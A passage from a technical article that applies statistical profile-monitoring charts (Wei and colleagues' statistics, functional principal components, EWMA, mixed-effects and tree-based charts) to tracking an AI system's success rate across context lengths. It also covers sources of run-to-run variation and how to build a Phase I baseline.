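Wei and colleagues generated 100 artificial Phase I curves at the same 314 depths, with a reference curve and noise level estimated from the real boards. The correlation between the noise at two depths d inches apart was exp(−8d), which gives 0.98 for adjacent readings and 0.45 for readings a tenth of an inch apart. The noise was normal in one version and in the other followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same variance but with much heavier tails.

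Wei and colleagues set the limits for an overall false-alarm rate of 5% and tested them on new curves, 100 from the in-control model and 100 for each fault. One fault added a sine wave, A·sin(10πx), which makes about three full waves across the board. The other added a local spike near the middle, of size set by B. The printed formula for the spike, Bφ(x − 0.3)/0.005 with φ the standard normal density, is almost constant over a board 0.6 inch thick, so it presumably lacks a division by 0.005 inside the brackets. With that division, the spikes are about 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 density units high. The table gives their reported share of curves that raised an alarm.

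| Noise | No fault | Sine, A = 0.75 | A = 1 | A = 1.25 | Spike, B = 0.02 | B = 0.03 | B = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 45% | 80% | 98% | 36% | 82% | 100% |
| Heavy-tailed | 8% | 21% | 62% | 100% | 12% | 44% | 95% |

The chart works well with normal noise. Even the smallest sine wave raised an alarm on 45% of curves, so if the fault persisted, an operator would wait an average of 2.2 curves for an alarm. The chart detects small faults less well when the noise has heavy tails. The smallest spike then raised an alarm on 12% of curves, compared with 8% when there was no fault. With 100 curves in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

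These simulations leave out two things that matter for AI. The noise had the same spread at every depth, so they did not test whether dividing by s(x) helps when the spread varies. They also used a 5% false-alarm rate, which is too high for most daily charts. Quantile-based limits for a lower rate need a baseline much larger than 100 curves.

### The chart on ten context lengths

In the running example, a fault lowers the success rate at 16,000 tokens from 0.80 to 0.65. Assume for now that the noise is normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.04 at every length, and ignore the small amount of noise that centring adds.

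Then s = 0.6745 × 0.04 = 0.027. The fault leaves the curve's median at 0.855, so centring does not hide the drop, and the fallen point scores 0.15/0.027 = 5.6. For T1 to have a false-alarm rate of 5% across ten points, each point may have a rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.51%. That corresponds to 2.80 standard deviations, or a limit of 2.80/0.6745 ≈ 4.2, which is well below the fallen point's score. Allowing for noise on the day, T1 raises an alarm on about 84% of days with the fault.

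T2 is much less sensitive to this fault. Without the fault, the ten absolute deviations add up to 11.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The fault raises the average of one deviation from 1.2 to 5.6, so the average sum rises by 4.4, or about 1.55 standard deviations. T2 crosses its own 5% limit on about 43% of days with the fault.

The order reverses when the damage is spread out. Suppose an update lowers the success rate by 0.10 at each of the five longest lengths. The curve's median falls by 0.05, because it is the average of the fifth- and sixth-highest points and only one of these has moved. After centring, all ten points are therefore off by only 0.05, with the five short lengths too high and the five long ones too low.

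| Change | Alarm from T1 | Alarm from T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate falls by 0.15 at one length | 84% | 43% |
| Rate falls by 0.10 at the five longest lengths | 46% | 80% |

Each figure is the chance of an alarm on a single day when the statistic has its own 5% false-alarm rate. Using both statistics under one overall rate would lower all four figures somewhat. A stricter rate would also lower them. At 0.5%, the limit for T1 rises to about 5.2, and T1 detects the single-length fault on 61% of days.

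The second change also shows a drawback of centring. The centred curve makes the model appear to have improved on short inputs, although it had not. An operator who gets an alarm from T1 or T2 should plot the uncentred curve before deciding which input lengths the fault affects.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a user could replace the largest deviation with a percentile, such as the 90th. On a board with 314 readings, this would ignore a few extreme ones. With ten context lengths, the 90th percentile would be close to the second-largest deviation, so the single-length fault would barely affect it.

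### Medians or means

Wei and colleagues note that the procedure still works if means and standard deviations replace medians and median absolute deviations, respectively. They expect this least-squares, or L-2, screening to be more efficient for clean data, while the L-1 version is more robust if Phase I contains outliers.

Using medians can keep one bad day from distorting an AI baseline. Suppose an operator has ten days of Phase I data at 64,000 tokens. On nine days the success rate is around 0.67, with the usual standard deviation of 0.04, and on the tenth a server problem cuts it to 0.17. The mean drops to 0.62 and the standard deviation quadruples to about 0.16, so a real fall of 0.15 would look like ordinary variation. The median and the median absolute deviation barely change.

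The median, however, is a poor choice for the centre of a ten-point curve. Because the curve slopes, its median is close to the average of the scores at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the other eight lengths have little influence on it. The median's standard deviation is about 0.027, compared with 0.0126 for the mean of all ten points. If the success rate falls by 0.02 at every length, centring removes the change completely from T1 and T2, so only D can detect it. If D gets a third of an overall false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a chart that uses the mean as the centre takes about 17 days on average to raise an alarm, while one that uses the median takes roughly 120.

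Using the mean has a smaller drawback when a fault affects a single length. The fault pulls the mean down by 0.015, so the fallen point appears only 0.135 too low and scores 5.0 instead of 5.6. This drawback is worth accepting for success rates, which lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot produce the extreme single readings that the median protects against.

Even 17 days is slow, because D, T1 and T2 are calculated for each curve separately. An EWMA of the curve's mean would be faster.

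### Where success counts break the assumptions

Density readings vary continuously, whereas a success rate based on 100 prompts moves in steps of 0.01. The shape of the rate's noise distribution also changes along the curve. At a rate of 0.60 the noise is nearly symmetrical, but at 0.95 the score can rise by at most 0.05 and can fall much further. Dividing by s(x) equalises the size of the noise but not the shape of its distribution, so the noise does not meet the model's requirement of stationarity.

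The median absolute deviation can misstate the spread of counts. With 100 independent prompts a day, it is 0.03 at a success rate of 0.80. At a success rate of 0.95 it is 0.01, although the standard deviation is 0.022 and the rule for normal noise would give 0.015. At 250 tokens, where the success rate is 0.95, a deviation of five percentage points is therefore enough for an alarm with a limit of 4.2. An unchanged model gets either no questions wrong or at least ten wrong on 3.4% of days, so this length alone produces false alarms at nearly seven times the intended rate of 0.51%. At 16,000 tokens, the false alarm rate is only about 0.2%.

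Limits taken from Phase I quantiles would prevent the extra alarms, but they would make T1 less sensitive at every length except the shortest. The whole curve shares one limit, which would have to rise until the shortest length no longer caused extra alarms. Scaling by standard deviations solves most of the problem. With the limit set at 2.80, the false-alarm rate is then about 0.4% at both lengths.

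A worse failure occurs when s(x) is zero. Wei and colleagues' theory requires s(x) to be positive everywhere, a condition that wood meets. But if a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly with a probability above 0.9931, it gets a perfect score on more than half of days. The median is then 1 and the median absolute deviation is 0, so a single wrong answer makes T1 infinite.

This can happen even when the success rate is not near 1, because a model may answer most questions in a fixed probe set the same way every day. If it always gets 95 of the 100 right and has a 10% chance on each of the other five, it scores exactly 0.95 on 59% of days, and s is again zero. An operator can set a minimum for s, such as 0.01, and recalculate the Phase I statistics and limits with it. The standard deviation is safer here too, since it is zero only if every Phase I day has the same score.

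### Where ten points are too few

The theory behind the smoothing also assumes that the points from all the curves together fill the horizontal axis densely and evenly. Individual curves may be sparse as long as the points differ from curve to curve. The running example doesn't meet this assumption because every curve is measured at the same ten lengths, so a year of data would contain 365 measurements at each length and none in between.

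Smoothing across such widely spaced points is risky, particularly at the ends. At 128,000 tokens, all the neighbours are on one side and have higher success rates, so the estimate is too high. The bias at an end is proportional to b rather than b², so the jackknife correction changes it from cb to 2cb − √2·cb, leaving 59% of it. Phase I curves would have the same bias, so the limits would allow for it and false alarms would not increase. But the chart would be less sensitive at the longest length, where long-context faults are most likely to appear.

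Wang's thesis provides some evidence that smoothing matters more on short curves. One of its data sets, from DuPont, records how well a crop-protection chemical worked at eight doses in each of 44 weeks. The amount of smoothing and the number of principal components (the main patterns of variation that the method keeps) could change which weeks looked abnormal. Among the wood boards, which had 314 readings each, the same ones looked abnormal with all four amounts of smoothing tested.

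The simplest remedy is not to smooth. Because the ten lengths are the same every day, the operator can estimate μ and s at each length from that length's own Phase I scores. D, T1 and T2 require no other estimates. Without smoothing, the estimates are noisier, but they preserve sharp drops, and collecting more Phase I days can reduce the noise.

Alternatively, the operator could draw new context lengths at random each day, so that the data gradually fill the axis and provide enough points for smoothing. This would also expose faults that fixed lengths of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens could miss, such as one that affects only inputs of around 50,000 tokens. Setting the limits would be difficult, however, because Phase I supplies the normal range of T1 and T2 only if enough of its curves have points in similar places to the new one. Wei and colleagues leave sparse, irregularly spaced curves as a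 problem for further research.

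## Charts based on smoothing, principal components and regression trees

Wei and colleagues' three-statistic chart does not use earlier Phase II curves, so it needs 17 days to detect a fall of 0.02 at every context length. It also does not account for which points on a curve usually move together. Other charts use these two kinds of information and can detect changes that D, T1 and T2 miss, but most need more data or stronger assumptions.

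### Familiar patterns and new ones

If the operator of the ten-length chart draws 100 new questions each day and asks them at every length, the whole curve drops on days when the questions are hard, even though the system has not changed. A fault at one length changes the curve in a way that hard questions do not. Functional principal component analysis can separate the two cases because it estimates from Phase I data how in-control curves usually vary.

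Centofanti sets out the standard procedure. The operator first replaces the readings yⱼ at points tⱼ with the smooth curve X(t) that minimises

Σⱼ (yⱼ − X(tⱼ))² + κ ∫ X″(t)² dt.

The first term penalises distance from the readings, the second penalises bending, and κ sets the balance between them. The curve usually consists of B-splines, which are short polynomial pieces that join smoothly.

Next, the operator subtracts the in-control mean μ(t) and divides by the in-control standard deviation at each point. The result is the standardised curve Z(t). The analysis then finds the pattern ψ₁ that accounts for as much of the variation among in-control curves as possible, the pattern ψ₂ that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Any curve is a sum of these patterns:

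Z(t) = ξ₁ψ₁(t) + ξ₂ψ₂(t) + …

The score ξₗ is the amount of pattern l in the curve. Over in-control curves it averages zero and has variance ηₗ. The operator keeps the first L patterns, usually enough to explain 70 to 90% of the variation, and charts two statistics:

T² = ξ₁²/η₁ + … + ξ_L²/η_L

SPE = ∫ (Z(t) − Z_L(t))² dt,

where Z_L is the part of the curve that the L patterns reproduce. T² is large if a curve contains an unusual amount of a familiar pattern. SPE, the squared prediction error, is large if the curve contains something that the familiar patterns cannot reproduce.

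Suppose the difficulty of the day's questions moves the whole curve up and down with a standard deviation of 0.04, and each length has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. With ten fixed lengths, the operator can skip the smoothing and replace the integral with a sum. The first pattern is an equal movement at all ten lengths and explains 82% of the variation, so one pattern is enough. If everything is normally distributed and each statistic has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, the limits are 9.1 for T² and 5.1 for SPE.

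| Kind of day | Average T² | Average SPE |
|---|---|---|
| All in-control days | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Hard questions lower the rate by 0.08 at every length | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| A fault lowers the rate by 0.15 at 16,000 tokens | 1.1 | 11.9 |

The hard questions cause no alarm, while the fault pushes SPE over its limit almost every day. But a real loss of ability at every length looks just like a day of hard questions, so the loss has to reach about 0.12 before T² raises an alarm on half of days. Asking the same questions every day avoids this problem.

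A simulation by Iguchi and colleagues shows why T² is not enough by itself. The in-control curves were sine waves of random height, and the faulty curves were the same waves moved up by a constant. A principal-component chart that used only T² failed to detect this shift, which would have appeared in SPE. T² probably missed it because a constant contains none of the sine pattern, so adding it leaves the main score unchanged.

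Centofanti's ferry example uses all these steps. It treats a voyage's four curves (emissions, speed, and wind along and across the ship) as one object, so a single pattern can combine, for example, high speed with high emissions. It uses 104 of the 144 Phase I voyages to estimate the means and patterns, and the other 40 to set the limits. Using the same voyages for both would make the SPE limit too low, because patterns fit the curves they were estimated from better than they fit new ones.

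Several of the 50 new voyages crossed a limit. The third had an abnormal T², which Centofanti attributes to the crosswind. The thirtieth crossed both limits, and all four variables contributed. Some of the crossings may be false alarms. Even if each limit equals the largest of the 40 values, an in-control voyage exceeds it with probability 1/41, so 50 in-control voyages would produce an average of about 2.4 false alarms across the two charts.

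An operator could treat several kinds of task like the ferry's four variables, with one length curve for retrieval, another for coding and so on. The R package funcharts implements the method. The method is less useful if the lengths vary independently and by the same amount, because they then share no patterns, and an operator would have to keep eight principal components out of ten to explain 80% of the variation.

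### Adding up evidence from successive curves

T² and SPE still use only one curve at a time. An EWMA detects small, lasting shifts sooner because it averages over successive days, which partly cancels the noise but preserves a shift that recurs every day.

In the version with the same questions every day, the mean of the ten points has a standard deviation of 0.0126. If the success rate falls by 0.02 at every length, the running average with λ = 0.2 is expected to fall by 0.004 after one day and 0.0134 after five. If the chart of the mean has an ARL0 of 600, as D had when it was one of three statistics with an overall rate of 0.5%, its lower limit is about 0.0127 below the usual mean, so the expected running average crosses it on the fifth day.

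| Lasting fall at every length | Mean wait, each curve judged alone | Mean wait, EWMA with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 107 days | about 17 days |
| 0.02 | 17 days | about 5 days |
| 0.05 | 1.3 days | 1.9 days |

The EWMA is slightly slower to detect the largest fall, because it gives the first bad day only a fifth of the weight. Centofanti describes an adaptive version that reduces this delay. If a new value differs from the running average by e, this version moves the average by λe when e is no larger than a threshold C, and by e − (1 − λ)C when e is larger. When it is applied to a single length with C = 0.08, a drop of 0.02 moves the average by 0.004, the same as in the ordinary EWMA, but a drop of 0.15 moves it by 0.086 instead of 0.03.

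An EWMA is also more sensitive to dependence between days. If the correlation between successive days is 0.3 and falls geometrically as days get further apart, the EWMA's standard deviation is 28% larger than under independence. Limits that an operator sets at three standard deviations, assuming independence, are then at 2.35 actual standard deviations.

### Smoothing along the curve as well

A chart of the mean still misses changes in the curve's shape. *Monitoring Profiles Based on Nonparametric Regression Methods* (Zou, Tsung and Wang, 2008) therefore applies the EWMA to the whole curve and combines it with smoothing. Wang's 2010 talk, *Nonparametric Profile Monitoring By Mixed Effects Modeling*, gives the chart's formulas.

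At each point x of a new curve, the operator subtracts the reference curve from the reading and divides the result by the standard deviation of the noise to get z(x). The operator then updates E(x), the EWMA of z(x) at that point.

Next comes local linear smoothing. Around each point, the operator fits a straight line to the neighbouring values of E, with more weight on closer ones, and takes the height of the line at that point as the smoothed value Ê(x). The charted statistic is

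Q = Σ E(x)² − Σ (E(x) − Ê(x))²,

where both sums run over the points of the curve.

Q measures how much better the smoothed curve fits the accumulated deviations than a flat line at zero. If the deviations are only noise, the curve stays near zero and Q is small, but Q grows when neighbouring points deviate in the same direction and the curve follows them. This is a generalised likelihood-ratio test of "no change" against the best-fitting smooth change. The full chart adds a term for changes in the amount of noise. *A generalized likelihood ratio test for monitoring profile data* (2021) describes single-curve and EWMA versions of a similar test, which can detect changes in the curve's position and spread.

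Zou, Qiu and Hawkins measured the benefit of smoothing in simulations with 25 points per curve and an ARL0 of 200. The change rose linearly from zero at one end of the curve to 0.6 noise standard deviations at the other. When it began after 20 in-control curves, an EWMA that treated the points as unrelated needed 38 further curves on average to detect it, while a version with smoothing needed eight. With a perfectly known baseline, the smoothed chart needed five. The baseline mattered more for a slope half as steep, which the smoothed chart detected after 17 curves with a known baseline and 97 with an estimated one.

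Smoothing is a disadvantage when the change is narrow or oscillates. Zou, Qiu and Hawkins also simulated sine-wave changes, all of the same height. With a known baseline, the chart took 3.1 curves on average to detect a change with half a wave across the curve, and 8.2 to detect one with three full waves. The smoothing window covered nearly half of the curve, which was more than one whole wave in the three-wave case, so the ups and downs partly cancelled.

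The same problem would affect the ten-length chart. Smoothing with the middle value of Wang's recommended bandwidth range combines each interior length with two neighbours on each side. The table shows the contributions to Q for a single curve, before averaging over time, if each point has a noise standard deviation of 0.04.

| Contribution to Q | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
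| Noise alone, on average | 10 | 4.5 |
| Fall of 0.02 at every length | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fall of 0.15 at 16,000 tokens | 14.1 | 4.8 |

Smoothing removes more than half of the noise and none of the general decline, but it also removes two-thirds of the fault at a single context length. It therefore helps detect gradual declines with context length but makes isolated faults harder to detect.

Cross-validation finds the bandwidth that best reproduces in-control curves, which may not be the best one for detecting an unknown change. Instead of choosing one amount of smoothing, Centofanti, Lepore and Palumbo (2025), in *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional Control Chart*, calculate T² for many combinations of smoothing and number of patterns. They convert each value to a p-value (the probability of a value at least as extreme from an in-control curve) and combine the p-values into one statistic. One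 option is to use the smallest p-value, so that strong evidence from a single combination is enough to raise an alarm.

The smoothed EWMA has also had a small test on real data. The data were nine new curves from a process that etches trenches into silicon wafers, and engineers had classified the last three as inferior. According to Zou, Qiu and Hawkins, the 2008 chart raised its alarm at the third inferior curve.

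The 2008 chart assumes normal noise, which is risky for success counts. Zou, Qiu and Hawkins tested a related change-point chart with limits calculated for normal noise and a target ARL0 of 200. The actual ARL0 was 78 with heavy-tailed noise and 55 with skewed noise. When they estimated the limits by resampling Phase I deviations instead, the ARL0 was about 200 in both cases.

Most of these charts also need the same measurement points on every curve. *Control Chart for Monitoring Nonparametric Profiles with Arbitrary Design* (Qiu and Zou, 2010) removes this requirement by building the EWMA weights into the smoothing, which gives more weight to readings that are recent and close to the point of interest. An operator who draws ten random context lengths a day could use this method. With λ = 0.1, the running estimate would carry about as much information as 19 equally weighted curves, or 190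 readings spread along the context-length axis.

### Curves that naturally differ from one another

Averaging over time causes too many false alarms if the operator underestimates how much whole curves vary. Suppose new questions shift the whole curve, measured at ten lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each point also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. The mean of the ten points then has a standard deviation of 0.0237. An operator who considers only the independent noise would expect 0.0126, and three-sigma limits based on that figure would give a false alarm every nine days instead of every 370.

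The mixed-effects chart by Qiu, Zou and Wang, which Wang's talk presents, allows for this variation. Its model for curve i is

yᵢ(x) = g(x) + fᵢ(x) + noise.

The curve g is common to all in-control curves, and fᵢ is the natural departure of curve i from it. The departures can have any smooth shape. The operator uses Phase I data to estimate how large they usually are and how they correlate along the curve.

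In Phase II, the operator first subtracts the reference curve from the readings. The current estimate at point s, after t curves, is then the value of a that, together with a slope b, minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ [yᵢⱼ − a − b(xᵢⱼ − s)]² × K((xᵢⱼ − s)/h) × (1 − λ)^(t−i) / ν²(xᵢⱼ).

K is again the kernel weight, and the power of 1 − λ gives recent readings more weight. Dividing by ν², the total variance from natural departures and noise, gives less weight to readings at points where curves normally vary a lot. The chart tracks the average squared estimate along the curve, again divided by ν².

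In the simulations, the target ARL0 was 200 and each new curve had 20 readings at random positions. The mixed-effects chart had an ARL0 between 193 and 208 for every kind of natural variation. A chart that ignored the variation had an ARL0 of 8.5 when each curve had a random tilt of the largest size tested. The mixed-effects chart also detected real changes sooner, taking 49 curves instead of 63 for one moderate lasting tilt.

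These results came from a baseline of 500 curves, and Wang recommends at least 80 curves with at least 40 readings each. Ten context lengths per curve are well short of those 40 readings. For a chart of the mean, however, the operator doesn't need the full model, because a standard deviation calculated directly from the daily means in Phase I already includes the natural variation between days.

### Several explanatory variables

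Whether a prompt succeeds can depend on its length, the position of the relevant fact and the amount of repetition. Smoothing over three variables is difficult because few prompts are close to one another in all three. The chart by Timme and colleagues uses regression trees instead. A tree divides the prompts with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the input is longer than 50,000 tokens, and predicts the average response within each group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees.

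The operator fits a tree or forest to each past curve and averages their predictions. For a new curve, the operator subtracts these averaged predictions from the readings and compares the distribution of the resulting residuals with that of each earlier curve's residuals. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 20% of one curve's residuals lie below zero and 35% of another's do, the distance is at least 0.15. The chart plots the largest of the new curve's distances from the earlier curves. The operator sets the control limit by resampling the Phase I data, so there is no need to assume a noise distribution.

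Timme and colleagues simulated curves with three explanatory variables, 512 random points and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The baseline had 20 or 40 curves, and the change came either immediately or after 30 further in-control curves. They repeated each case 5,000 times. When the change affected the whole surface, trees and forests both detected it almost at the first curve. On average across all tests, forests needed 27% fewer curves to detect a change than the best competing method and had a 76% lower false-alarm rate.

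The results were worse when the change affected only a tenth of the points. The average waits for the smallest such change on a nonlinear surface, when it started immediately, were as follows.

| Method | 20 baseline curves | 40 baseline curves |
|---|---|---|
| Single trees | 43.7 | 22.2 |
| Random forests | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Competing method | 16.6 | 16.9 |

Making the local change larger did not reliably speed up detection. With forests and 40 baseline curves, the wait for an alarm rose slightly, from 4.4 curves to 5.2, when the affected readings moved by 8.8 noise standard deviations instead of 5.8. This is probably because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends on how many residuals have moved past a given value, not how far they have moved. A change in a tenth of the points can add at most 0.1 to the distance, and the limits in the simulations were about 0.14, so the change could trigger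 an alarm only when noise also contributed to the distance.

This is a serious weakness for right-or-wrong answers. In the running example, the fault at 16,000 tokens turns about 15 of the day's 1,000 answers from right to wrong, so it moves the distribution of residuals by at most 0.015, while the limit for 1,000 points would be about 0.1. The tree chart is better suited to continuous scores, such as response time, and to changes that affect many prompts. Forests take more computation than single trees, sometimes more than twice as much.

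### Curves with only ten points

Iguchi and colleagues remark that nonparametric methods have needed about 100 points per curve, which is fair for many baselines but too strong for new curves. The two nonparametric examples in their comparison used 240 and 748 points, but Zou, Qiu and Hawkins simulated new curves with 25 points, and the mixed-effects simulation used 20. In both simulations, the baseline curves had more points than the new ones.

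Their own method reduces the requirement to ten by not estimating a smooth curve. It treats the ten readings as correlated normal variables and estimates their means, variances and correlations from Phase I. The operator then calculates a p-value for each reading on a new curve, which measures how unusual that reading is given the other nine. The chart plots either the smallest p-value, which responds to a fault at one point, or the geometric mean of all ten, which responds better to changes along the whole curve.

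Conditioning on the other points can make a fault much clearer. In the earlier example, question difficulty moves the whole curve by 0.04 and each length has independent noise of 0.02. A drop of 0.08 at one length is only 1.8 standard deviations when the operator looks at that length alone. But if the other nine lengths are at their usual level, the day's questions were probably of ordinary difficulty, and the point is 3.8 standard deviations below the value predicted from the other lengths.

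The simulations used a baseline of 1,000 ten-point curves and a target ARL0 of 1,000. The new chart detected a constant shift about as fast as a T² chart of all ten readings, except that the smallest-p-value version was slower for very small shifts. That version was faster when random noise gradually replaced the signal at one point, and slightly slower when the second part of the curve changed direction. The gain in speed over an ordinary T² chart is therefore modest. The p-values also show which points are unusual, which is a more practical advantage.

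The method works with few points per curve but needs many curves. With ten lengths, it requires estimates of ten means and 55 variances and covariances. In a test on 192 glass panels with 25 readings each, the smallest-p-value version had a high false-alarm rate, which fell when Iguchi and colleagues enlarged the baseline. At one curve a day, a baseline of 1,000 curves would take almost three years to collect. The assumption of normality is also doubtful for success rates near 1.

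### Which chart to use

When the ten lengths are fixed and the questions are the same every day, the most practical choice is an EWMA of the curve's mean together with a single-curve chart such as T1. The EWMA detects slow general declines, and T1 detects isolated faults. If the questions change daily and move the whole curve, SPE is better than T1 at separating a fault from a hard set of questions. Running all the charts at once would make each less sensitive, because they would share one overall false-alarm rate.

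The last column of the table is a judgement based on the assumptions and simulations, not on trials with language models.

| Chart | Assumptions about shape | Assumptions about noise | Points per curve | Detects best | Fit to AI curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, T1 and T2 (Wei and colleagues) | Smooth reference curve, or none at fixed points | No set distribution, but the same behaviour along the curve | 314 in tests; ten possible without smoothing | Large shifts in height, local faults, broad changes in shape | Good for sudden faults, if scaled by standard deviations |
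| T² and SPE (Centofanti) | Smooth curves with a few shared patterns | No set distribution if limits come from Phase I curves | Enough to smooth; ten possible without smoothing | Unusual amounts of familiar patterns, and new patterns | Good when questions change daily or there are several kinds of task |
| Smoothed EWMA (Zou, Tsung and Wang) | Smooth change from the reference curve | Normal and independent | 25 in simulations | Small, lasting, gradual changes along the curve | Good for slow declines; poor for a fault at one length |
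| Mixed-effects EWMA (Qiu, Zou and Wang) | Smooth common curve and smooth natural departures | Independent, with constant variance | At least 40 advised for the baseline; 20 in simulated new curves | Small lasting shifts among naturally varying curves | Good in principle, but needs more lengths and a long baseline |
| Tree ensemble (Timme and colleagues) | None; allows several variables | No set distribution | 512 in simulations | Changes that affect many points | Suits continuous scores; weak for right-or-wrong answers |
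| Gaussian process (Iguchi and colleagues) | No set formula; same points every time | Normal | 10 | Points that disagree with the rest of the curve | Right number of points, but a very long baseline |

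## Building the baseline and setting the false-alarm rate

All the charts described so far take their reference curve, their measure of spread and usually their limits from Phase I. A chart raises too many false alarms if the Phase I curves vary less than the system normally does, and it misses faults if they vary more. An operator therefore has to know why an unchanged system's scores vary before deciding how to collect the baseline.

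### Why an unchanged system gives different scores

The most obvious cause of variation between runs is the random choice of tokens. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They also set the temperature to zero, which should make the software always pick the most probable token, but the results still varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points.

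Much of this remaining variation comes from rounding, which can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a server adds numbers depends on its chips and on how many requests it is processing together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

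A model's wording can change without affecting its score, but its accuracy can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test varied by up to 9% between these combinations at temperature zero. The test has only 30 problems, so 9% is about three answers.

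A baseline that covers several types of chip is wider, so it is less sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues check whether a provider is running the model it advertises by comparing the provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy. When they pooled baseline data from two types of chip for Qwen3-30B, they could still detect large changes, but a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect. An operator who controls the hardware should keep it fixed. Users of a hosted endpoint can't, so their baseline has to include whatever machines the provider normally uses.

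The load on a provider's servers changes with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested whether scores change with it by asking a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term drift but attributed 20% of the variance in scores to daily and weekly cycles, with a swing of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

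The evidence for these rhythms is weak, however. Their analysis tested about 88 frequencies at a 5% significance level, so noise alone would produce about four significant peaks, and they found six. The size of the variation also looks like noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so the standard deviation for averages of ten independent answers should be 0.082. The published figures imply about 0.083, which leaves little room for differences between hours. Other systems and tasks may behave differently, so operators should measure day-to-day variation themselves.

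The grader and the wording of the prompts can matter more than any of this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three language models graded answers on a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements between graders about particular answers for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no AI grader, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. But small rewordings can greatly change the text of an answer. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026), the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs when prompts were repeated exactly at temperature zero, and 57% when they were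 slightly reworded.

Differences between graders have little effect on a control chart if the operator always uses the same grader with the same instructions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI essay graders repeat their own scores reliably but that each has its own bias. A constant bias affects the reference curve and the new curves alike, so it largely cancels. The grading instructions need as much care as the choice of model. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing one grader's temperature altered its measured agreement by at most 0.6 percentage points, while changing the grading prompt altered agreement by more than 5 points for one pairing of grader and tested model.

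### Reused questions and runs within one hour

As the ten-length example showed, the binomial formula overstates the noise when the questions are the same every day, so limits based on it are too wide. Let pᵢ be the system's chance of answering question i correctly, and p the average of these chances. If the answers are independent, the variance of the daily success rate is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by the number of questions, and

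average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p(1 − p) − variance of pᵢ across questions.

The binomial formula uses p(1 − p) without subtracting the variance of pᵢ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the left-hand side "prediction variance" and the variance of pᵢ "data variance". Data variance matters only if the operator draws new questions every day instead of reusing the same ones.

One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 31.4% of the 500 tasks over ten runs. The standard deviation across those runs was 1.0 percentage points, but the binomial formula gives 2.1. Three-sigma limits from the formula would be 6.2 points from the centre, so a chart that used them would usually miss a five-point fall, even though that is five times the measured standard deviation.

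Fixed questions therefore make a chart more sensitive, and so does averaging several answers to each. Wang estimates that a comparison of two models on the 164 coding problems of HumanEval can detect a difference of about 11 points if each model gets different questions, and a difference of 2 to 4 points if both get the same questions and their answers are averaged. However, the result applies only to those questions, so a fixed probe set can show that the system has changed, but an improvement on it may not carry over to other questions.

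The opposite mistake is to measure the variation by running the probe set many times within one hour. Suppose the success rate at one context length has a standard deviation of 0.022 between runs in the same hour, and day-to-day changes in conditions add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. Single daily scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.022² + 0.02²), or about 0.03. Limits based on the hour's runs are only 2.2 of these from the centre, so false alarms come about every 39 days instead of every 370. If the system also scored 0.02 above its usual rate in that hour, the centre line is too high and false alarms come about every 17 days. More runs in the same hour would not help, because they all share that hour's conditions.

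Repeated runs still help show how much the days differ. The operator can ask each question several times within an hour, calculate the variance of the answers to each question, and average these variances. Wang shows by simulation that this is far more precise than comparing the total scores of a few runs. If the daily scores vary clearly more than this within-hour estimate predicts, conditions that change from day to day are adding variation, and the baseline has to cover enough days to include it.

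### Collecting and cleaning the curves

Phase I curves should come from the same procedure as the later ones, with the same questions, grader, number of answers and time of day. If an operator averages five independent runs for each baseline curve but later uses one run a day, the limits will be too narrow by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. Tschisgale and Wulff advise collecting data over whole weeks. Their evidence for rhythms is weak, but the precaution is sensible because a baseline from weekdays alone doesn't show how the system behaves on Sundays.

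The operator should also save every answer, along with the time, any error messages and the versions of the model, the grader and the test software. With the saved answers, the operator can regrade the whole baseline if the grader has to change. The other records help explain odd curves.

The operator should remove a curve from the baseline only if something other than its score shows that it is faulty, such as a log entry for a failed connection or a grader that crashed halfway through. Deleting curves because they look extreme removes real variation. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the operator deletes everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, the standard deviation of the remaining scores is 12% too small. Three-sigma limits based on it give a false alarm every 120 curves instead of every 370. After a second round of the same deletion, they give one about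 every 73 curves.

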